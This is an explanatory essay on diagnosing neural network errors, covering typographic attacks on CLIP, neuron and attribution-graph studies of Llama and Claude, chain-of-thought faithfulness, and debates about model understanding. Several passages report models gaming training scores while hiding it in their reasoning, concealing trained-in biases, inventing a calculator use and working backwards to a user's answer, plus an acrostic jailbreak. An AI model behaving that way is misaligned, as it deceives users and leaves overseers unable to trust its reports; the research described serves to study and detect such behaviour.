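Goh and colleagues measured how often this happens. They printed a word eight times, always in the same places, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the top label to the intended one. Before they added any text, the classifier labelled 74.2 per cent of the photographs correctly. For a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" printed on it, the classifier gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent.

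| Text added | Intended label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The piggy bank is better evidence for the explanation than the iPod, because the researchers predicted that error from what a neuron responded to. They found "iPod" by trying the names of the ImageNet classes one after another. For the piggy bank, they started from a neuron that responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and inferred that adding dollar signs to a picture would make the network classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that this worked on a picture of a dog, an error that would have been hard to guess from the picture alone.

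However, these tests changed only the picture, not the activations inside the network. They show that the text caused the error, but dollar signs also activate other neurons, any of which could have mattered more than the finance neuron. A direct test would keep the dollar signs in the picture, set the finance neuron back to its activation for the unmarked dog, and check whether the label returned to a breed of dog. Goh and colleagues did change activations directly in one experiment, though it didn't involve an attack. They raised the activation of single neurons on a blank picture and confirmed that the scores of the matching emotion words went up.

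Single neurons may not explain every error CLIP makes. OpenAI noticed that the model could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but found no neuron for the city and no clear combination of neurons such as "California" and "city". If CLIP placed a photograph in San Francisco by mistake, researchers using the method that worked for the piggy bank would not know which neurons to examine.

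### Why 9.11 came out larger than 9.8

In October 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, released a tool for examining the neurons of Llama 3.1, an open language model. Its demonstration used a mistake that many language models made at the time, answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The tool listed the neurons that contributed most to the answer and grouped them by their descriptions. Some groups concerned the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model answered correctly.

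The explanation makes sense because 9.11 does come after 9.8 if the numbers are dates or chapter and verse, so on this account the model correctly answered a different question. Transluce also changed the network itself, which Goh and colleagues did not do for the apple.

A commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' announcement, reports a similar repair. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r. The active neurons included groups for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is short for rupees. When the commenter suppressed those neurons, the model correctly counted two. This is one person's report of one success, and such reports rarely mention attempts in which suppressing neurons had no effect.

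Suppressing neurons can also correct an answer without removing the cause of the error. Suppose the score for "9.11" is only 0.2 above the score for "9.8". Any disturbance that lowers the first score by 0.3 relative to the second will reverse the answer, whatever the disturbed neurons represent. A useful control would be to suppress the same number of equally active neurons that have nothing to do with dates or the Bible. If that also changed the answer, the descriptions of the original neurons would explain very little.

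Testing other pairs of numbers would help separate the possible causes. If an association with the September 11 attacks causes the error, the model should do worse with 9.11 than with 9.12. If the model confuses the numbers with dates in general, it should also make errors on 3.16 and 3.9, but not on 45.11 and 45.8, which can't be dates. Those two could still be Bible verses, because Genesis has fifty chapters. No book of the Bible has 201 chapters, so an error on 201.11 and 201.8 would need another explanation, such as the model comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers.

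### How an attribution graph is built

Transluce's tool showed which neurons mattered but not how they influenced one another. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which are meant to show the steps between a question and an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model.

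The researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the model's neurons with features that are easier to read. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder learns to produce what the layer's neurons would add to the running total. At layer ℓ it computes

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\bigr), \qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

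The first equation computes the features' activations a from the running total x. JumpReLU passes a value on only if it exceeds a threshold. The second adds up the contributions of features in this layer and all earlier ones to give ŷ, an approximation of the neurons' output. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises using many features at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which only a small number are active on any one token.

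If the transcoder alone replaces the neurons, the model's output often changes. With the best transcoder, a small 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms, called error nodes, that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the neurons. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one position in the text to another, and keep them fixed. The combined model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but may compute it differently.

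With attention fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here a_s is the activation of an earlier feature s and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to feature t. Each product is one arrow in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm removes those with little influence on the answer. With its usual settings, it keeps about a tenth of the nodes, which still explain about 80 per cent of the behaviour that the full set explained. People then examine and name the remaining features and group similar ones.

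Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A weaker connection also runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

Such a graph describes the substitute, so the researchers test it on the original model. They name and group the features before testing, then suppress or strengthen a group and rerun the model. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some of the agreement between a graph and its tests is automatic, because the procedure holds the earlier layers at values that match the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which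 the procedure does not guarantee.

### An invented answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the AlexNet paper, but Karpathy did not write it. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model apologised and said it could not name a paper with confidence. They wanted to know why it had not also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

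They had already studied two simpler questions, which asked what sport Michael Jordan plays and what sport Michael Batkin plays, the second being a name the model doesn't know. When a person asks the model a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. A third group, which the researchers call "known answer" and "known entity" features, responds to familiar people and things and suppresses both other groups. This suppression is strong for Jordan, so the model answers "basketball", but too weak for Batkin, so the model declines to answer.

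The researchers tested this by strengthening the known-answer features in the question about Batkin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the probability that the model would begin to decline to answer fell from 99.7 to 9 per cent, and its most likely answer became "chess", at 51 per cent. For Batson, the effect grew as the researchers strengthened the same features further. At five times a reference level, the model described him as a researcher with several papers but still would not name one. At fifteen times, it called him an American author and invented a work called "The Batson Principle".

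In the question about Karpathy, the known-answer features were weakly active without any intervention. The model evidently recognised the name, which was enough to hold back the default. To see how a weak signal can determine the outcome, suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature becomes active when its inputs add up to more than 1.5.

| Question about | Default input | Unfamiliar name | Known answer | Sum | "Can't answer" |
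|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 3.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 | inactive |
| Batkin | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | active |
| Karpathy | 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.4 | 1.1 | inactive |
| Karpathy, known-answer features suppressed | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | active |

The result matched the prediction in the last row. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the other two groups became more active and the model declined to name a paper. This case meets the standard for a confirmed explanation better than the other two because the researchers identified an internal cause, had evidence for it from other questions, and reversed the error by suppressing that cause.

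After the intervention, the model's answer described Karpathy as the author of numerous influential papers and included a question about which field interested the user. It contained no statement that the model lacked information about his papers. In the longer version of the original answer, the model then generated a correction that named a paper Karpathy really did co-write. So missing information can't fully explain the false answer, and the signal that the model had some information about his papers was not entirely wrong.

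The explanation also covers only why the model answered when it might have declined. Lindsey and colleagues offer only a plausible guess about why it chose the AlexNet paper, which is that Karpathy and the paper are both well known in the same field.

### A failure to refuse

The same researchers traced another failure with a better control. They used a prompt that hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words and asks how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally refuses such a request, but here it spelled out the word and began to answer before it stopped. The graph shows that the disguise worked at first because the model promoted each letter separately and had no active feature for the whole word until it had written the word out.

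The model still didn't refuse right after writing the word. The graph could not explain why, because it shows only the effects of active features. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the bomb with the request to make something. At that point in the answer, they raised a feature for making a bomb to ten times the level it reached later, and the model could then refuse immediately. Raising features that respond to bombs in general did not make a refusal the most likely response at any strength, and the probability of one never rose above 6 per cent.

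A comparison like this would make Transluce's demonstration more convincing. It would show that just any strong disturbance was unlikely to have produced a refusal, and it would support the specific claim that the model was missing the connection between "bomb" and "make".

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples, which they call a biased sample, from these successes. The figure covers prompts of all kinds, so nobody knows the success rate for errors in particular. It may well be lower, since models tend to make mistakes under several of the conditions in which the method fails.

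Lindsey and colleagues list several conditions that limit the method. If a prompt mentions something obscure, the transcoder may have no feature for it, and the graph is then dominated by error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers have not yet managed prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Each graph explains a single token, but a mistake in a long argument may not occur at any one token. Questions of the form "why did the model not do this?" are hard for the same reason as in the bomb example. Many errors, including Karpathy's case, are omissions of this kind. The researchers could solve his case because they had already found the missing features in the questions about Batkin and Jordan.

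The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. If the model picks option B in a multiple-choice test, the graph may show that it attended to option B but not why, which is what someone investigating a wrong answer would want to know. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added a way to explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, though this makes the graphs larger.

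One defense of these accounts is that an explanation of an error doesn't have to describe the whole computation, only identify something without which the error would not have occurred. The researchers did this for the Karpathy error without understanding most of the model's other computation. Their finding also shows where to look for ways to reduce invented answers, because the same known-answer features are involved when the model invents a book by Batson.

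The main weakness of this defence is how strong the interventions had to be. To change an answer, the researchers often had to push features to many times their normal level or to large negative values that never occur in ordinary use. They take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. If unfamiliar-name features promote refusal, strengthening them should also have made the model decline the question about Jordan, but it kept answering "basketball" until the intervention was strong enough to break the model. The experiments show that the known-answer signal can decide whether the model answers, but not how much it contributes to that decision when nobody intervenes. The untraced part of the mechanism may contain equally important causes.

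A model with a known fault allows a rough check. Marks and colleagues trained a version of a language model to exploit supposed weaknesses in the system that scores answers during training. Its training data included fictional documents describing how the scoring system gives recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found features for the scoring system's biases and traced a path from them to the answer. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "vegetables". But the path was weak, and ordinary features for herbs and ingredients pushed the model towards "chocolate" more strongly, apparently because training had also taught it the habit directly. Someone who stopped looking for causes after the suppression test succeeded would have missed this stronger one.

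### Asking the model how it added two numbers

Asking a language model why it gave an answer is faster than tracing how it got there. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two on an easy sum, 36 + 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, and when they asked how it had got there, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The graph shows a different method, with two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the result as "near 92". The other uses only the last digits and a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The researchers found the same features when they traced the sum in the longer conversation, so the model had not switched to the school method when it was about to explain its answer.

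They also showed that the last-digit features work as described. These features were active while the model completed a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it apparently worked out the year 1995 from the volume number and the year the journal began. The researchers deliberately caused an error with the last digit they expected by replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9". The most likely year became 1998, with a probability of 66.6 per cent, while the probability of 1995 fell from 98.6 to 18.2 per cent.

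The answer 95 was correct, but the difference between the two methods would matter if it were wrong. Suppose the model answered 85. A teacher who believed the model's account would conclude that it had forgotten to carry the 1. On the traced method, the model would have estimated the sum too low, perhaps at 88, and then chosen the nearest number ending in 5, which is 85. An estimate of 101 would lead to 105, which forgetting to carry can't produce. The two explanations therefore predict different errors, and practice in carrying would not improve a poor estimate.

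Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to add through whatever changes in its weights lowered the loss, and to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the calculation. The false account may therefore simply be the most likely text after such a question, rather than an attempt to deceive.

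### Reasoning written before the answer

An explanation that a model gives after answering may be less reliable than one it writes while working. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. This reasoning can influence the answer because the model uses its earlier text as input when it continues, but it may not include the actual cause of the answer.

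Turpin and colleagues raised doubts about whether a model's stated reasoning explains its errors in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hidden bias, for example by making A the correct answer to every sample question that came before. The bias lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning supported the wrong answers with arguments about the question and systematically left out the bias that had produced them.

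The models that Turpin and colleagues tested had no special training in long reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on two models that had such training. They asked each question with and without a hint at the answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. A faithful chain of thought should mention the hint in these cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of them and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

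In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so on more than 99 per cent of the prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the flaw in its reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. In those five settings, an engineer who read the reasoning to find the fault would almost always have missed it.

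These rates may not apply to every kind of error. A model can use a hint in a single step without writing anything down, but in a long calculation it may depend on the intermediate results it has written. A wrong number in one of those lines can cause a wrong result, and an investigator can test this by correcting the number and letting the model continue from there.

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to examine the computation behind the steps a model writes out. In one prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it did use the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, though the researchers say they could have missed one.

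In a third prompt, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards, dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5, the model's figure moved away from 0.8, and when they changed the user's suggested answer, the reasoning ended at the new number. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the number is in radians, so the made-up figure happened to be close, and a reader who checked it with a calculator might have taken it for honest but imprecise work.

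A reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of this research, compares the invented step to the way the model writes verse. The model often picks a rhyme such as "rabbit" before it starts a line, then writes towards it. It can likewise start from the result it is going to give and write steps that lead there. The graphs don't show why the model used the user's suggestion, because that depended on attention. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, whereas someone investigating an unexpected error usually doesn't.

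Training can make a model's written explanations worse. Training had penalised the model that recommended chocolate soup for any mention of the scoring system's biases, and its answers concealed them when it was asked. Yet a feature representing such biases was active in each of 100 short test conversations. Asked about law schools, the model ended 42 per cent of its answers with advice to call the emergency services and 56 per cent with a reminder to vote. When researchers suppressed the bias features, the rates fell to 6 per cent and zero. The graph had led to a cause that the model was trained not to disclose.

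In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability, or how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether a model can observe itself

A model might still have some access to its own activations, even if it usually explains itself by imitating people. Asking it about its reasons is a poor test, because we can't tell a good guess from an observation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey instead added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's layers while it was processing an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The model could not infer the concept from the text, which contained no trace of it. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

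This is some evidence that a model's reports can depend on its internal state. But an investigator relying on them would get no answer four times out of five, even when the experimenter had made the pattern strong enough to notice. Explaining an error is also harder than reporting a pattern, because the model would have to identify which of its many active features changed the answer, and it can't test a feature's effect by rerunning itself without it.

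In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied the related topic of verbalizable representations, the parts of a model's internal activity that it can put into words. *J-Space* (2026), an article on this work, treats the headlines about it with caution and notes that many earlier papers had promised to read a model's mind. Even a complete list of these representations would leave a gap in explaining errors such as a wrong sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the words to describe the method it used, which involved estimates and last digits, but it described carrying the 1 instead.

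## What an error shows about what a model knows

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly even though it described its method wrongly. When a model's answer is wrong, people often conclude that the model lacks the knowledge the question called for.

Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples to mean that image classifiers do not learn "the true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label, so they compared the networks to a Potemkin village. They added that a network can label its test pictures correctly without truly understanding the task.

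When invisible changes to the pixels lead GoogLeNet to label a panda "gibbon", the error suggests that the network doesn't know what a panda is, since a person who knows wouldn't change their answer. But networks differ in how confident they are when they are wrong. A network whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern got 55.4 per cent of altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. Confidence that low is close to a "don't know" answer, whereas GoogLeNet's confidence in "gibbon" was almost total. Even high confidence in a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, because people also confidently misremember things they know.

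### The dispute over understanding

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe unpredictable errors as a key sign that AI systems lack understanding. They write that human understanding relies on concepts, mental models that include knowledge of causes. A network trained on text may instead rely on correlations between words, which can fail without warning.

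In one test, the language model BERT was given an argument for letting felons vote, which mentioned someone who had stolen a car at 17. It had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT came close to human accuracy on such questions. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" helped to predict the correct choice. When they changed the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT did little better than guessing.

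People who attribute understanding to language models point to their fluent text, their scores on reasoning tests and their steady improvement with size. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Anyone who believes that a model understands a concept still has to explain why it sometimes gets that concept wrong. The usual explanation is that the model had the knowledge but failed to use it.

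Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a subject as being able to answer questions about it satisfactorily, so wrong answers directly count against understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also describes accounts that require a suitable internal model of the world. On those accounts, a wrong answer is only indirect evidence, and someone would have to look inside the network to find out what caused it.

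### Three readings of one wrong answer

Opacity makes this hard to do. The label "gibbon" is compatible with at least three different accounts of what GoogLeNet had learned about pandas.

| What GoogLeNet had learned | Why it answered "gibbon" | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Only cues that usually accompany pandas | The attack disturbed the cues | It also fails on ordinary pandas without these cues |
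| What a panda looks like | Other signals outweighed this knowledge | Removing those signals brings back "panda" |
| A different category that usually coincides with "panda" | The altered picture falls outside that category | It applies the category consistently to new pictures |

The last row would apply if the network's category depended partly on predictive patterns that people do not see. Nobody can tell from GoogLeNet's weights which account is right, so people on each side can continue to hold their view.

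### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies an old distinction from cognitive science to such errors. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may lose track of a long sentence without forgetting the grammar. Firestone argues that researchers should put people and machines under similar constraints before inferring that the two differ in what they know.

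The panda test did not compare GoogLeNet and people on equal terms. GoogLeNet received exact brightness values, including changes too small for a person to see. It also had to choose one of 1,000 labels, none of which meant "a panda with a strange pattern over it". If the more precise input caused the error, blurring the altered picture until it contains roughly the detail a person can see should restore the label "panda".

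This distinction can excuse any failure, because someone defending the model can always suggest an obstacle that prevented it from showing its knowledge. The distinction is useful only if the defender names the obstacle beforehand and the model then succeeds once researchers remove it. The change must also not give the answer away. A student who solves a problem once allowed to use paper probably knew the method, but the solution shows much less if the teacher wrote the method down for them.

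Some failures leave visible signs of unused knowledge. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether language models notice faulty premises in requests for recommendations. Among 31,172 responses from seven models that write out their reasoning, 6,625 (21 per cent) identified the faulty premise in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Someone who read only those answers would underestimate what the models had detected. However, the result covers only one kind of omission, and a model that never detects a faulty premise may lack the relevant fact.

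Models can also be better at judging answers than at producing them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the reference for eight weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7 per cent of the questions correctly when judged against it, but 95.3 per cent of its verdicts on answers matched those of GPT-5.4. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it appears, because finding one flaw in an answer is easier than producing a complete solution, and if most answers deserve the same verdict, a model can agree often without understanding them well.

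### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Two studies from 2025 argued that models lack knowledge that their results seem to require. The studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines concepts that models can define but not use.

Their argument begins with exams for people. Someone who thinks that the three lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write every haiku wrongly in the same way, so an examiner needs only a few questions to detect the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. If f is a person's interpretation of the concept and f* is the correct one, any person whose f agrees with f* on the keystone S must agree with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if this fails:

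$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S,\quad \text{but } f\neq f^*$$

If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, an exam written for people would not be a valid test of the model. This would challenge the suggestion in *Understanding Understanding* that an explanation can replace answers to many similar questions that were not asked.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write its own under certain constraints, and edit others so that they did or did not fit the concept. In two further tests, models judged examples they had written and graded their own answers to questions. The researchers doubled the published failure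 rates for classification and for these two tests, so 1 means no better than chance.

| Test | Published rate | Actual share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Writing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Disagreeing with its own example | 0.22 | 11% |
| Misgrading its own answer | 0.62 | 31% |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look worse. But the reply overcorrects by also halving the rates for writing and editing, although the paper's caption mentions doubling only for classification.

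Its more important objection is that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and added correct classifications to the keystone, but models that passed the longer test did only slightly better on ten further questions. That standard is demanding if all ten answers must be right, since someone who gets each question right 95 per cent of the time would get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also did not measure how people perform. Instead, they show examples of mistakes that they say no person who understood the concept would make. Even the critic doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

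The tests of self-agreement help to distinguish the three readings. GPT-4o disagreed with its own examples about 32 per cent of the time, so it probably wasn't applying a different concept consistently. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with its own examples only 2 per cent of the time but misclassified about 24 per cent of the examples it was given. R1 may therefore have applied consistent concepts that differed from the researchers' own. Some of the labels are also open to dispute, because the psychological examples came from Reddit posts and three psychologists labelled them by majority vote.

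One of the paper's own examples is better explained by knowledge the model failed to use than by knowledge it lacked. GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly, then supplied a word that did not rhyme, and when asked, recognised that it did not. A model that produces text one token at a time may write a line before checking whether it rhymes. If so, letting it revise the poem should remove many such errors.

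All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates don't show how often models released in 2026 make such mistakes. The rates are still evidence that a correct definition was not enough to predict correct use in the models tested.

### Orbits without gravity

Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the growth of human understanding with astronomy, where Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and Newton later explained them by gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would also get from orbits to gravity. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

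A network can make such predictions without using forces. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at the origin, in units where gravity has a strength of 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), continuing the circle puts it next at (0.980, 0.199). Newton's method instead uses only the last two positions and the pull of the sun:

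$$r_{\text{next}}\approx 2r_{\text{now}}-r_{\text{before}}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{r_{\text{now}}}{|r_{\text{now}}|^3}$$

This gives 2 − 0.980 − 0.04 = 0.980 for the horizontal position and 0.199 for the vertical one, the same result to three decimals. An observer who sees only the predictions can't tell which method the network uses.

Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the trained network new tasks. They made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the planets' positions, velocities and masses, and briefly trained a copy of the network on each. If the network had organised what it learned around these quantities, the copies should have treated similar physical situations alike. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

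They also trained the network to predict the force on a planet, then had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance r. For five samples of simulated solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

$$F\propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

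which does not contain the distance at all. Nor do two of the others. A control method that received the true physical quantities produced forces from which the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

These formulas probably don't describe five laws that the network had learned. The search will fit a formula even to poor predictions, and a different sample can produce a different formula. But the poor predictions are still evidence that the network lacks a usable representation of force. The control shows that the examples were enough for a method that already had the physical quantities, whereas the network had to work them out from positions.

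The network might also have failed because a light planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so no network could infer the size of the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including the true force at two moments for every test system, so that only the distance varied. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the network still failed to recover Newton's law.

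### A reply about how the network received the data

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that this network had not learned Newton's law but trace the failure to its design. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of 768 numbers, which started at random values. The network therefore started with no information that neighbouring bins were close together in space.

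Liu and colleagues tested how much of this geometry it had learned by looking for a direction t in the lists E that best reproduced the true coordinates x:

$$\min_t \sum_i (E_i\cdot t-x_i)^2$$

This is a simple probe, a small model that researchers fit to a network's internal numbers to see what information they contain. The best direction accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, which run from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the sun. The typical error was therefore about 11 such distances, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. Liu and colleagues consider a map this inaccurate too poor to support a law that depends on distance. Yet the network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have kept precise information about them in some form. That information may have been in later layers, or in a curved arrangement that a straight-line probe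 misses.

They then trained a new network on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the earlier positions so that small mistakes would not build up. Given a long record of past positions, this network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When they limited it to the most recent positions, they found representations of Newton's forces inside it.

The original error therefore showed that one transformer had not learned to use gravity, but it was not evidence that transformers cannot learn it. Liu and colleagues' result also supports the third reading, because a network that fits ellipses has learned something true about orbits, though not what the test on forces required.

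### When a language model should already know the law

Vafa and colleagues also tested the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text almost certainly included Newton's law. They gave each model a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and an "outcome" for ten of them, without telling it that the outcomes were sizes of forces. Each model had to predict the remaining outcomes, and most of the predictions were poor.

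The task was possible. In the published example, the outcome is 0.0000290767 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and 0.0000290934 when it is at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each outcome by the planet's squared distance from the sun gives almost the same number both times (0.02118 and 0.02119). Anyone who suspected gravity could therefore predict an outcome of about 0.0000323 at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66).

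The models may have known the law without recognising that it applied, which would be a failure to use knowledge. Or they may have recognised that it applied but made mistakes in hundreds of calculations. Telling the models that the outcomes were forces would test the first explanation, and giving them a calculator would test the second. If they still failed with both kinds of help, it would be much harder to say that they knew the law in any useful sense.

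More recent results suggest that such failures may not be lasting limits. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) introduced 70 research-level physics problems on which the best model without external tools, GPT-5, scored 5.7 per cent. The paper suggested that such a test might remain difficult for new models for a substantial time. A year later, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reported a score of 32.29 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same number of problems, although the test conditions may have differed.

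That paper also shows why researchers must confirm that an answer is wrong before they use it to judge what a model knows. Specialists reviewed 56 of the problems and found faults in 21. They repaired 19, excluded the other two, and worked out new reference solutions. They attributed only five errors to the model.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for hidden knowledge comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. They also trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for probes trained on a network with random weights.

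These probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear ones did badly. In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that linear probes also work if they are trained to distinguish "mine" from "theirs" instead of "black" from "white". A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong categories.

A successful probe has the opposite weakness, because the network may not use the information that the probe decodes to produce its answer. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, one for an animal's shape and one for the colour of the background, and the later layers use only the first. A probe can decode the background colour perfectly even though changing that number would never affect the label. A powerful probe can also compute something that the network never computes, just as a good classifier could find the panda in the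 raw pixels.

Li and colleagues addressed this by changing the activations so that the probe read a different board, then checking which moves the network predicted. Its predictions mostly fitted the changed board, with an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The represented board therefore influenced the predicted moves.

Later work has questioned how complete this board is. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that an Othello network computes with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules rather than one coherent model of the game. Many local rules can together keep track of most of a board, so this finding is consistent with the result of the intervention. It suggests that errors would come from positions that no rule covers well, which the network could represent wrongly.

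Vafa and colleagues got mixed results in their own tests. In one, they assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network briefly on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different move orders that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, and one without that training scored 0.708. The Othello-trained transformer was worse at distinguishing different boards, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

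Yet training on the game helped with tasks that depend on the board in a regular way. After further training, the Othello network identified which colour had more tiles with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer that started untrained. The two results may be compatible. A network that stores squares separately can count tiles easily, but storing them this way does not lead it to treat two boards that differ by one tile as completely unrelated, which the random labels require.

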